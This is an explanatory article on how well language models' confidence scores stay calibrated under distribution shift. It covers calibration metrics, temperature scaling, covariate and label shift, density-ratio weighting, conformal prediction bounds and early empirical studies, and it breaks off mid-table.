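# Language model calibration under distribution shift and in unfamiliar domains

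## Calibration, confidence and distribution shift

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Confidence here means an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an answer is correct. People can use this estimate to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

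Researchers measure calibration on questions whose answers they know. People then use the model on other questions, perhaps from a specialist field, another language or a later year. A difference between the data used to measure calibration and the data the model is later used on is called a distribution shift. The first set of data is the source and the second is the target. The question is how well calibration on the source predicts calibration on the target.

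### The definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as a condition that must hold at every level of confidence c:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 97 were right, it would be underconfident by 7 points.

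The probability in this formula is taken over a distribution of questions, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition "depends crucially" on which distribution is used. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of trivia and tax-law questions, all at 80% confidence, and gets 95% of the trivia and 65% of the tax law right. It is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but a tax adviser who asks it only tax-law questions gets answers that are overconfident by 15 points. Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a particular set of questions, and a calibration figure means little without the name of its dataset.

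### Where the confidence comes from

There are three common ways to get a confidence out of a language model.

Token-probability confidence uses probabilities the model already computes to generate text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word) is picked, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are easiest to use with multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and read off the probability of each letter. For open questions, they had the model write an answer, showed it that answer with the options "True" and "False", and used the probability of "True" as the confidence.

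Confidence in a free-text answer is harder to score, because the answer has several tokens and many possible wordings. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. The score still depends on the wording, because the model divides its probability among wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

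Agreement confidence avoids this by sampling. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning, and uses the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. If seven of ten replies give Paris, two give Rome and one gives Berlin, the answer is Paris with confidence 0.7. This requires generating ten replies instead of one.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct, for instance by requesting "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". This method can be used even when a provider hides the token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and it may not match the probability the model assigned to the answer.

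Papers use these labels for different measures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates its "token probability" score from the digits of the stated confidence, weighting each by its probability. Its "self-consistency" score is the average of the confidences stated alongside the majority answer, whereas other papers count votes.

Measured confidence also depends on the prompt used to measure it. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models on four datasets fixed and changed only the text before each answer when they read its token probability. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. With the bare question, the answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. With the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. Comparisons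 between source and target data therefore have to use the same prompt, or the effect of a prompt change will be mistaken for distribution shift.

### Measuring it

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands of confidence, often ten bands of width 0.1. Each band b holds n(b) of the n answers, with a share acc(b) correct and an average confidence conf(b):

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

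The 100 answers at 90% fall into a single band and give an ECE of 0.20.

ECE is easy to read but has known faults. With fixed bands, it can be substantially biased and depends on where the bands lie. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, relies mainly on other measures. The more serious fault is that an uninformative model can score perfectly. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always returning the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

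The Brier score closes this loophole. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the running example, the 70 correct answers contribute 0.01 each to the Brier score and the 30 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. Giving every answer 50% confidence would have produced the same score. Giving every answer 70% would have produced 0.21, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score equals the unpredictability of the outcomes, minus a term for how well the confidence levels tell cases apart, plus a term for miscalibration. Some papers, including Ovadia and colleagues', compute it over every answer option instead of over right and wrong, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

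AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) looks only at order. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, with confidences c₊ and c₋:

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋)

A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

### Ranking is not calibration

Take 100 answers, 50 of them right, and three ways of attaching confidence to them.

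| Confidence on right / wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% / 90% | 0.45 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The middle row replaces each confidence c in the top row with 0.9 + 0.1c. This preserves the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, and a user who knew to reject everything below 95% would make no mistakes. But a user who took the numbers at face value would accept 50 wrong answers, believing each had a 90% chance of being correct. The confidences in the bottom row are calibrated but can't be used to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

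This holds for any strictly increasing rescaling, which *Beyond ECE* (2026) states as a proposition. If a shift distorts the confidence values but preserves their order, some labelled examples from the target distribution are enough to fit a correction. No increasing rescaling can restore an order that the shift has disrupted.

Kadavath and colleagues report a real case close to the middle row. They trained a classifier on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC on arithmetic was 0.928 and its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.987 and 0.042 for a classifier whose training had included arithmetic. The trivia classifier ranked the arithmetic questions in nearly the right order but assigned them poor probabilities.

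### Temperature scaling

Recalibration adjusts confidence after training, with a rule fitted on labelled examples, and leaves the model alone. The most common rule is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score zₖ for each of K options and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The highest pₖ is the new confidence. Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger T brings each probability closer to 1/K, and a T near zero brings the top option's probability closer to 1. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. To find T, one picks the value that gives the lowest log loss on a labelled calibration set.

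The rule does not need the raw scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the probabilities will do, and with two outcomes, right and wrong, a confidence c becomes

c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

For the 100 answers at 90%, the best T is about 2.6, which turns 0.9 into 0.7.

Adjusting a single number, the temperature T, can greatly improve calibration. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of an image classifier with 100 categories from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three evaluations for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. Fitting T on a small calibration set is risky, however. If the model happens to make no mistakes on the set, the fit drives T to zero and every later answer gets a confidence of 100%, as Mattei and Loureiro warn.

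Temperature scaling preserves the order of answers by confidence when there are two outcomes, but with more options it can occasionally swap two questions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a pair with confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at temperature T = 1 that become 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Raw scores of (0, −1, −1) and (0, −0.1, −3) produce these figures. Raising the temperature shifts more probability to the first question's two moderately lower-scoring options than to the second question's one much lower-scoring option. Such swaps require finely matched scores, so for most purposes temperature scaling corrects the confidence values without changing the ranking.

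Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. The T of 2.6 above lowers 90% confidence to 70% because answers at 90% are right 70% of the time on the source data. If such answers are right half the time on the target data, the corrected 70% is still 20 points too high. If they are right 85% of the time, the correction changes the model from 5 points overconfident to 15 points underconfident.

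### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for a question and y for its correct answer.

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions, p(x), changes while the correct answer to each question, p(y|x), stays the same. An example is testing a model on general trivia and then using it to answer pharmacology questions.

Under label shift, the distribution of correct answers, p(y), changes, while the distribution of questions for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of an epidemic in which pneumonia becomes more common but produces the same symptoms, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have it. The same shift can affect a question-answering model that judges whether claims are true. Suppose that on a source where half the claims are true, the model is right about 80%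 of the claims it marks true at 80% confidence. If only one claim in ten is true on a new source, and true and false claims are worded as before, Bayes' rule reduces the odds that such a verdict is correct from 4:1 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%.

Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same question has a different right answer. For example, "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" has a new answer after a change of government. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy and review, calls this "label shift" and gives the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Because terms vary between papers, it helps to check a paper's formula before relying on its vocabulary.

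Real target distributions often mix these kinds of shift. A recalibration rule uses only the model's confidence, not the question, so a covariate shift in the questions can become a concept shift in the relation between confidence and correctness. In the pharmacology case, every question keeps its correct answer, but answers given with 90% confidence may be right 85% of the time on trivia and 60% of the time on drugs. Establishing the conditions under which calibration survives requires proof.

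### What counts as unfamiliar

In older work on image classifiers, "out of distribution" fairly clearly meant an input from outside the closed list of categories a network had learned. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, argues that this definition no longer works for models trained on open-world data, which have no fixed list of categories. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise calls the boundary between in and out of distribution blurry for language models trained on web-scale text. Such a model may have seen the test question, a paraphrase of it, or a forum thread about it, and outsiders usually cannot check because the training data are too large to search well and often not public.

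The taxonomy uses the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers treat the test data as different from the training data without verifying it. In its review of 619 experiments from 449 papers, the share of assumed shifts had risen over the preceding five years, and they occurred mostly where researchers tested a pretrained model directly. One way to avoid this assumption is to train a model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a small model and simple generated stories that should contain no typos, then adds typos to the test stories. This creates a clean shift, but it provides little evidence about which data would be unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web.

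It helps to ask: unfamiliar compared with what? There are four bodies of data to compare with:

- the pretraining data, from which the model got most of its knowledge
- the fine-tuning data, which shaped how it answers and, in some cases, how it expresses confidence
- the data used to fit a recalibration rule, such as the temperature
- the data on which somebody reported its calibration

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Kenyan land law. The statutes may well be in the pretraining data, but the fine-tuning data may contain no legal questions, the developer may have fitted the temperature on trivia, and the published ECE may come from a multiple-choice exam. A mismatch with each of these causes a different problem. If the subject is missing from pretraining, the model lacks the knowledge and its accuracy drops. If the subject is far from the fine-tuning data, the model's learned habit of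 expressing doubt may not carry over. A temperature fitted on trivia may correct the model's confidence by the wrong amount. If only the exam differs from the user's question, the model may have no problem, but the published ECE doesn't measure its calibration for this use.

A task can be out of distribution for a classifier even when the underlying model has seen plenty of similar data. Kadavath and colleagues also tested their trivia classifier on Python programming problems, which they counted as out of distribution. That was true for the classifier, which was trained only on trivia, but about 10% of the underlying model's pretraining data was code.

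## What can be proved about calibration and coverage when the data change

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to two kinds of question, familiar and obscure. It gets 95% of the familiar ones right and 45% of the obscure ones. On a benchmark where nine questions in ten are familiar, its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

and it is perfectly calibrated. On an even mix its accuracy is 70%, so the same 90% confidence is 20 points too high. The model has not changed, and it is as good at each kind of question as before. Only the mix is different.

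Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence but is right on 95% of familiar questions and 45% of obscure ones. If a share m of the questions is familiar, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.5m, which equals 0.90 only when m = 0.9. Temperature scaling can't calibrate the model on both kinds of question, because it maps 90% to the same number for both. Lowering 90% to 70% matches confidence to accuracy when half the questions are familiar, but the model is then underconfident by 25 points on the familiar questions and overconfident by 25 on the obscure ones.

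### When calibration survives a change of mix

Write a(g, c) for the accuracy on questions of kind g that the model answers at confidence c, and m(g, c) for the share of kind g among the target's answers at that confidence. The target accuracy at confidence c is

Σ m(g, c) × a(g, c)

with the sum running over the kinds. Suppose the mix changes but each a(g, c) stays put. If a(g, c) = c for every kind, the sum equals c whatever the shares are, because the shares add up to 1. If a(g, c) differs from c for even one kind, a target made up only of that kind is miscalibrated. So calibration survives every change of mix exactly when it holds within each kind of question.

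This condition gets harder to meet as the kinds get narrower. If each question is its own kind, a model that always gives the same answer to a question is either always right or always wrong on each kind. To stay calibrated on every possible selection of questions, it would have to give 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. Realistic guarantees therefore cover a limited list of kinds.

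Calibration errors that cancel on average are common in real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for them in 12 language models on four benchmarks. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, then averaged the signed error (correctness minus confidence) over each neighbourhood. They checked the resulting overconfident and underconfident regions on held-out data. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. In some of the other combinations, the models were overconfident almost everywhere, so little of the error cancelled. Temperature scaling reduced the overall error but often made calibration worse on inputs where it had been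 good.

### Reweighting the source

If only the mix has changed, and somebody knows how, the source data can still give the right answer. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probability densities of a question x in the source and the target. The density ratio

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

is above 1 for questions that are more common in the target. Counting each source example w(x) times makes the source look like the target.

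In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for familiar questions and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for obscure ones. Out of 1,000 source answers at 90% confidence, 900 are to familiar questions, with 855 right, and 100 are to obscure questions, with 45 right. The weighted accuracy is

(855 × 5/9 + 45 × 5) / (900 × 5/9 + 100 × 5) = 700 / 1,000 = 0.70

which is the target accuracy, computed without a single target label.

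Weighting makes the estimate noisier, since half the total weight now rests on 100 answers. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here, so the 1,000 weighted answers give about as precise an estimate as 360 unweighted ones.

Density ratios also explain how multicalibration can prepare a model for targets that nobody has seen yet. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap and which the developer picks in advance. More generally, the developer can list weighting functions h(x) instead of groups. At each confidence level, the average of correctness minus confidence, weighted by h, must then be zero for every h on the list. If the density ratio for a target is on the list, the model is calibrated on that target, because reweighting by the ratio turns the source average into the target average. *Bridging Multicalibration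 and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) recaps this result from earlier work by Kim and colleagues, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends it to ratios that functions on the list can approximate well. The developer still has to write a list that covers the shift that actually happens, and label enough source examples to check each entry.

The usual way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the target, the odds p/(1 − p) are proportional to the ratio. This works for a handful of numerical measurements, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) call it statistically and computationally infeasible for prompts in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, because the space of possible token sequences is so large. A classifier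 can easily tell trivia from pharmacology by vocabulary alone. Its odds are then close to zero on almost all the source questions and enormous on the target ones, so reweighting leaves almost no usable source data.

Even a perfect ratio corrects only for a change in the questions. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that a classifier adapted to the target domain using unlabelled inputs can still be miscalibrated there.

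### Two worlds with the same questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 pharmacology questions at 90% confidence, and all the labelled source data are trivia. Consider two possible cases, one in which 900 of the pharmacology answers are right and one in which 600 are. The labelled trivia data, the pharmacology questions, and the model's answers and confidences are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only these gives the same result in both. If it certifies the model as calibrated, it is wrong in the case with 600 right answers, and if it rejects the model, it is wrong in the case with 900. Its estimate of the model's pharmacology accuracy is off by at least 15 percentage points in one of the two cases.

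More unlabelled questions don't help, because they are the same in both worlds, but a few labels are useful. Among 100 randomly chosen pharmacology answers, about 90 should be right in one world and about 60 in the other, and those counts are easy to tell apart.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one p(y|x) on the target. Assuming covariate shift meets this condition when every target input could also have come from the source. Assuming label shift also meets it, but the two assumptions can give opposite answers from the same data.

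The model in the earlier example judges whether claims are true and is right 80% of the time on a source where half of them are. Suppose it marks plausible-sounding claims true and the others false, and both verdicts are equally accurate. On the target, only 26% of the claims sound plausible. Under covariate shift, a plausible claim is as likely to be true as before, so the model's "true" verdicts are still right 80% of the time. Under label shift, 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims sound plausible, as before. Only one claim in ten is then true (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26), and the "true" verdicts are right only 31% of the time, as calculated earlier. The unlabelled claims are consistent with either kind of shift. Garg and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for a pair of overlapping bell curves.

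An assumption about how the data change makes quite a lot possible. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates a classifier's calibration error on unlabelled target data, assuming label shift and that the target has no answer categories missing from the source. Methods can also work well in practice without a stated assumption. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers above it equals the source accuracy, then use the share of target answers above it to estimate target accuracy. On image and text benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts, and one can't tell from unlabelled data whether a given shift is one of them.

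Agreement confidence has the same limit. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fit confidence to agreement between pairs of replies to unlabelled prompts from the target. Let S be the probability that another reply gives the same answer. Their guarantee bounds the average gap between the confidence and S. For correctness, the triangle inequality gives

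|P(correct | c) − c| ≤ |E[S | c] − c| + |P(correct | c) − E[S | c]|

Adding unlabelled prompts shrinks the first term on the right, but slowly, and halving the bound takes about 64 times as many prompts. The last term is the difference between how often the model agrees with itself and how often it is right. It is large for a model that keeps making the same mistake, and measuring it requires labels.

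### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on attaching an accurate probability to one answer. Instead it outputs a set of answers built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The common version, split conformal prediction, takes a trained model as it is and needs n labelled calibration examples that played no part in the training. For a multiple-choice question it works like this:

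1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a question. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives to that answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each calibration example and sort the n scores.
3. For a target of 1 − α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and a 90% target, this is the 90th smallest score. Call it q.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most q.

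If q is 0.85, the set contains every option with probability at least 0.15. If the model gives a question's four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. Sets tend to be larger when the model is less certain.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the score of the new example's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct answer. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

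However, the 90% is an average over questions, so it has the same weakness as calibration on a mixture. Sets that cover 95% of familiar questions and 45% of obscure ones have 90% coverage on the benchmark and 70% on the even mix. Requiring 90% coverage on every individual question is too strict. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, when the prediction is a number, any method that meets this requirement for all distributions must return intervals with infinite average length, except at inputs that recur with positive probability.

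### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Once the calibration examples have fixed q, "the set contains the correct answer" is an event. Averaged over calibration sets, its probability is at least 1 − α for a fresh source example. If the target lies at distance d from the source, the probability for a fresh target example can be lower by at most d:

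coverage on the target ≥ 1 − α − d

At a distance of 0.3, a 90% coverage guarantee therefore drops to 60%. Coverage can fall that low. If 90 of 100 typical source questions have sets containing the right answer, replacing 30 of those 90 with new questions whose sets miss the right answer lowers coverage to 60%.

Most shifts reduce coverage by less than the bound allows. The benchmark with 90% familiar questions and the even mix are at distance 0.4, so the bound guarantees only 50% coverage on the even mix, but coverage there is 70%, as worked out above. Coverage fell by only half the distance because the two kinds of question differ in coverage by 50 points rather than 100.

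The distance d depends on the correct answers as well as the questions, so nobody can compute it from unlabelled target data. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof of the bound in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* and call estimating the distance impractical without the densities. A classifier has a score for every possible answer, and the correct answer's score must lie between the smallest and the largest of these. They use this to bound the coverage gap, averaged over all values of α, from unlabelled inputs alone. This second bound must hold whatever the correct answers are, so it can be loose. They mostly use it to weight the calibration examples, choosing weights that minimise it.

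### Repairing coverage with known weights

Weighted conformal prediction, from Tibshirani and colleagues, applies density ratios to the sorted scores. Each calibration example i gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where x is the new question, and the new question's own share, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to a score of infinity. The threshold q is then the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. Under covariate shift with the true ratio, this restores the full guarantee of 1 − α.

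The share at infinity protects coverage against questions unlike anything in the source. At a 90% target, if w(x) is more than a ninth of the total weight of the calibration examples, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer, so it is certain to include the correct one but is useless.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the unshifted test data and 82.2% of the shifted data. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted data to 90.8%, and weighting with ratios estimated by a classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between splits after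 weighting because the effective sample size was smaller.

These results are good, but the case was easy. The shift was a pure covariate shift by construction, and it had exactly the form that logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, can fit. The data also had only five variables, which makes them much simpler than a page of text. Even so, the other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that a data point came from the target. That makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the forest's probabilities at 0.99.

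The same approach works for label shift, with ratios of answer frequencies in place of ratios of question densities. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with that version.

### Bounds for an unknown shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the assumption of covariate shift. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, with higher weights for examples that seem more like the target. The new example has weight 1. Let vᵢ be the weight of example i divided by the total. For independent data, they prove

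coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ vᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

This bound is most useful when the data drift. Suppose half of a large calibration set is old, at distance 0.3 from today's questions, and half is recent, at distance 0.02. With equal weights, the guarantee is 90 − 32 = 58%. Giving the old half zero weight raises it to 90 − 4 = 86% but discards half the data. Giving every calibration example zero weight would restore the full 90%, but every prediction set would then contain every possible answer.

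When all the calibration examples come from one distribution, the simpler bound of 1 − α − d guarantees higher coverage. At distance 0.3, it guarantees 60%. The bound by Barber and colleagues guarantees only about 39%, even in its sharper form, which replaces 2d with 2d − d².

On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long period, while the version with fixed weights stayed close to it. Fixed weights also preserve the guarantee if the data are exchangeable, whereas the density-ratio method loses its guarantee if the weights are wrong. But nothing limits how large the distances can be, and without further assumptions, the theorem doesn't establish whether coverage will be too low or too high.

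A stronger version of the bound measures distances between the scores instead of the raw data. This version can be much tighter, because two sets of questions can look completely different and still produce similar scores. It is the basis for the adaptation to language models.

### A version for language models

Lin and colleagues change weighted conformal prediction in two ways. First, an embedding model turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a classifier estimates the density ratio from these numbers instead of the text. Second, a fixed weight λ, set to the largest weight among the calibration examples, replaces the new question's own weight, which can be enormous after a large shift. All target questions then share one threshold. The method needs a batch of target prompts but no target labels.

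With these changes, coverage can fall short of 1 − α by up to a weighted average of the distances between the scores before and after swapping a calibration example with the target example. Lin and colleagues show that this shortfall is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions. This condition is plausible for some pairs of subjects, but a model can do well on one question and badly on another with almost the same embedding.

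The fixed weight limits how often the method returns every answer, but can't prevent it. The share of the weight at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. If n_eff is below 9, this share exceeds 10%, so at a 90% target the method returns every answer.

They tested the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions, in a version with 17 subjects and six options per question. For each of 16 open models, from families such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The coverage target was 90%.

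| | Standard conformal prediction | Domain-shift-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Median coverage over subject pairs | Below 90% for several models | Higher than the standard version for every model |
| Pairs well below 90% | Some for every model | Substantially fewer |
| Average set size | Smaller | Generally larger, by a "modest" amount |

For several models, a threshold set on one exam subject missed its coverage target on more than half of the other subjects, even though the question format stayed the same. Results were similar with a score that ranks the options and adds up their probabilities, and with other embedding models and classifiers. Raising λ above its default made the sets much larger for little extra coverage, while lowering it risked undercoverage on the pairs with the largest shifts.

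Larger sets always cover at least as much, so higher coverage alone doesn't show that the weights put the extra answers where the shift makes them necessary. Lin and colleagues argue that they do, because coverage rose most on the pairs where the standard method had fallen furthest short and barely changed where it was already adequate. This is suggestive, but raising every threshold would tend to produce the same pattern, since a pair that already has 97% coverage has little room to improve. A comparison with uniformly enlarged sets of the same average size would be a better test. The main comparison was with standard conformal prediction only, and all the questions were multiple choice. Free-text answers would need a different score and a different way of measuring set size.

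### Assumptions that unlabelled data cannot confirm

These theorems apply to a deployed model only if their assumptions hold in deployment. The model's user usually has labelled source data and a stream of unlabelled target questions, which can sometimes refute an assumption but can't confirm one.

| Result | What must hold | What unlabelled target questions can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within each kind survives a change of mix | Accuracy at each confidence stays the same within each kind | New kinds of question, but not a change in accuracy |
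| Standard conformal prediction | Source and target examples are exchangeable | A difference in the questions, but not in their correct answers |
| Density-ratio weighting under covariate shift | Each question keeps its correct answer, the source covers the target's questions, and the ratio is accurate | Poor overlap between source and target, but not changed answers |
| Label-shift corrections | Questions with a given answer look the same as before | Some violations |
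| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | Independence for the form given above, and small distances for a useful guarantee | Some large distances, but never that all are small |
| Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction | Similar embeddings go with similar scores | Poor overlap, but not whether the scores behave similarly |

*KMM-CP* (2026), a practical variant of density-ratio weighting, relies on the overlap assumption and on correct answers staying the same. The overlap assumption is much easier to check. If a classifier separates source and target questions perfectly, the overlap is poor, but checking whether a question has kept its correct answer requires looking up the answer. Label shift can be surprisingly easy to refute. Under label shift, plausible claims in the claims example must make up between 20% and 80% of the target, whatever share of the claims is true, so a target with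 10% would rule label shift out. The observed 26% is compatible with label shift but doesn't establish it.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) examine what is lost without such assumptions. They require coverage within each class, the questions that share a correct label, rather than on average. Returning every label always achieves this, but the sets must be small to be useful. They construct two targets that have the same inputs and labelled source data but need different thresholds. Any rule that uses no target labels and covers every class on both targets must return larger sets than necessary on one of them.

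Their remedy is an audit, in which somebody labels a random sample of target examples from each class and uses them to set the thresholds. With ten classes, a 90% coverage target and 95% confidence that every class meets it, the audit needs at least 57 labelled examples per class before it can return anything smaller than the full list of labels for that class. Accurate thresholds need more examples, and halving their error takes about four times as many. The guarantee applies to the distribution that supplied the labelled examples, so a target that keeps changing needs fresh labels.

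## Whether larger and better-trained models stay calibrated on unfamiliar data

Theorems about calibration under shift rest on assumptions that users often can't check. Researchers have instead tested models of many sizes on labelled data that differ from the source data, partly to find out whether large models trained on varied text stay calibrated without correction.

Larger and better-trained models might stay calibrated on unfamiliar data for two reasons. Training on more text covers more subjects, so fewer questions are unfamiliar to the model. Pretraining also rewards calibration directly, because a model minimises its log loss by giving each possible next token its true probability. Even small models do this well. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured expected calibration errors between 0.004 and 0.016 on text prediction for ten Pythia models with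 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But a model that is well calibrated at predicting the next token can still be badly calibrated about whether its answers are correct.

### Early experiments, 2019–2022

These experiments used models that are now obsolete, but some were better controlled than later ones because the researchers chose both the source and target data.

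Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on pictures damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The damage didn't change the correct labels, so they could measure accuracy and calibration at every strength. Both got worse as the damage increased, with every method they tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network had a median ECE of 0.127 across the damaged versions, and a quarter of the versions had an ECE of 0.288 or more. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures reduced these figures to 0.049 and 0.180. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks, reduced them further to 0.037 and 0.110.

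Good calibration on clean data did not reliably predict good calibration under shift. The temperature-scaled networks were well calibrated on clean and slightly damaged pictures, but their ECE rose sharply with stronger damage. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some input categories with random ones, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Doubling the number of filters in the networks improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium to strong damage.

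The text experiment was more limited. A small network learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and was then tested on posts from ten other topics. None of its possible answers was right for the new posts, so the test could only show whether it became less certain. Of the methods tested, only ensembles were consistently less certain on the new topics.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested whether pretraining helps calibration on unfamiliar data. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained language models, with two smaller networks without pretraining. They trained each model on one dataset per task and tested it on another. The tasks, with the test datasets in parentheses, were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), spotting paraphrases (Twitter) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence (HellaSWAG).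 The table gives ECE on these test datasets, including for ESIM, the larger of the two networks without pretraining.

| Target | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature scaling | RoBERTa, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Twitter | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
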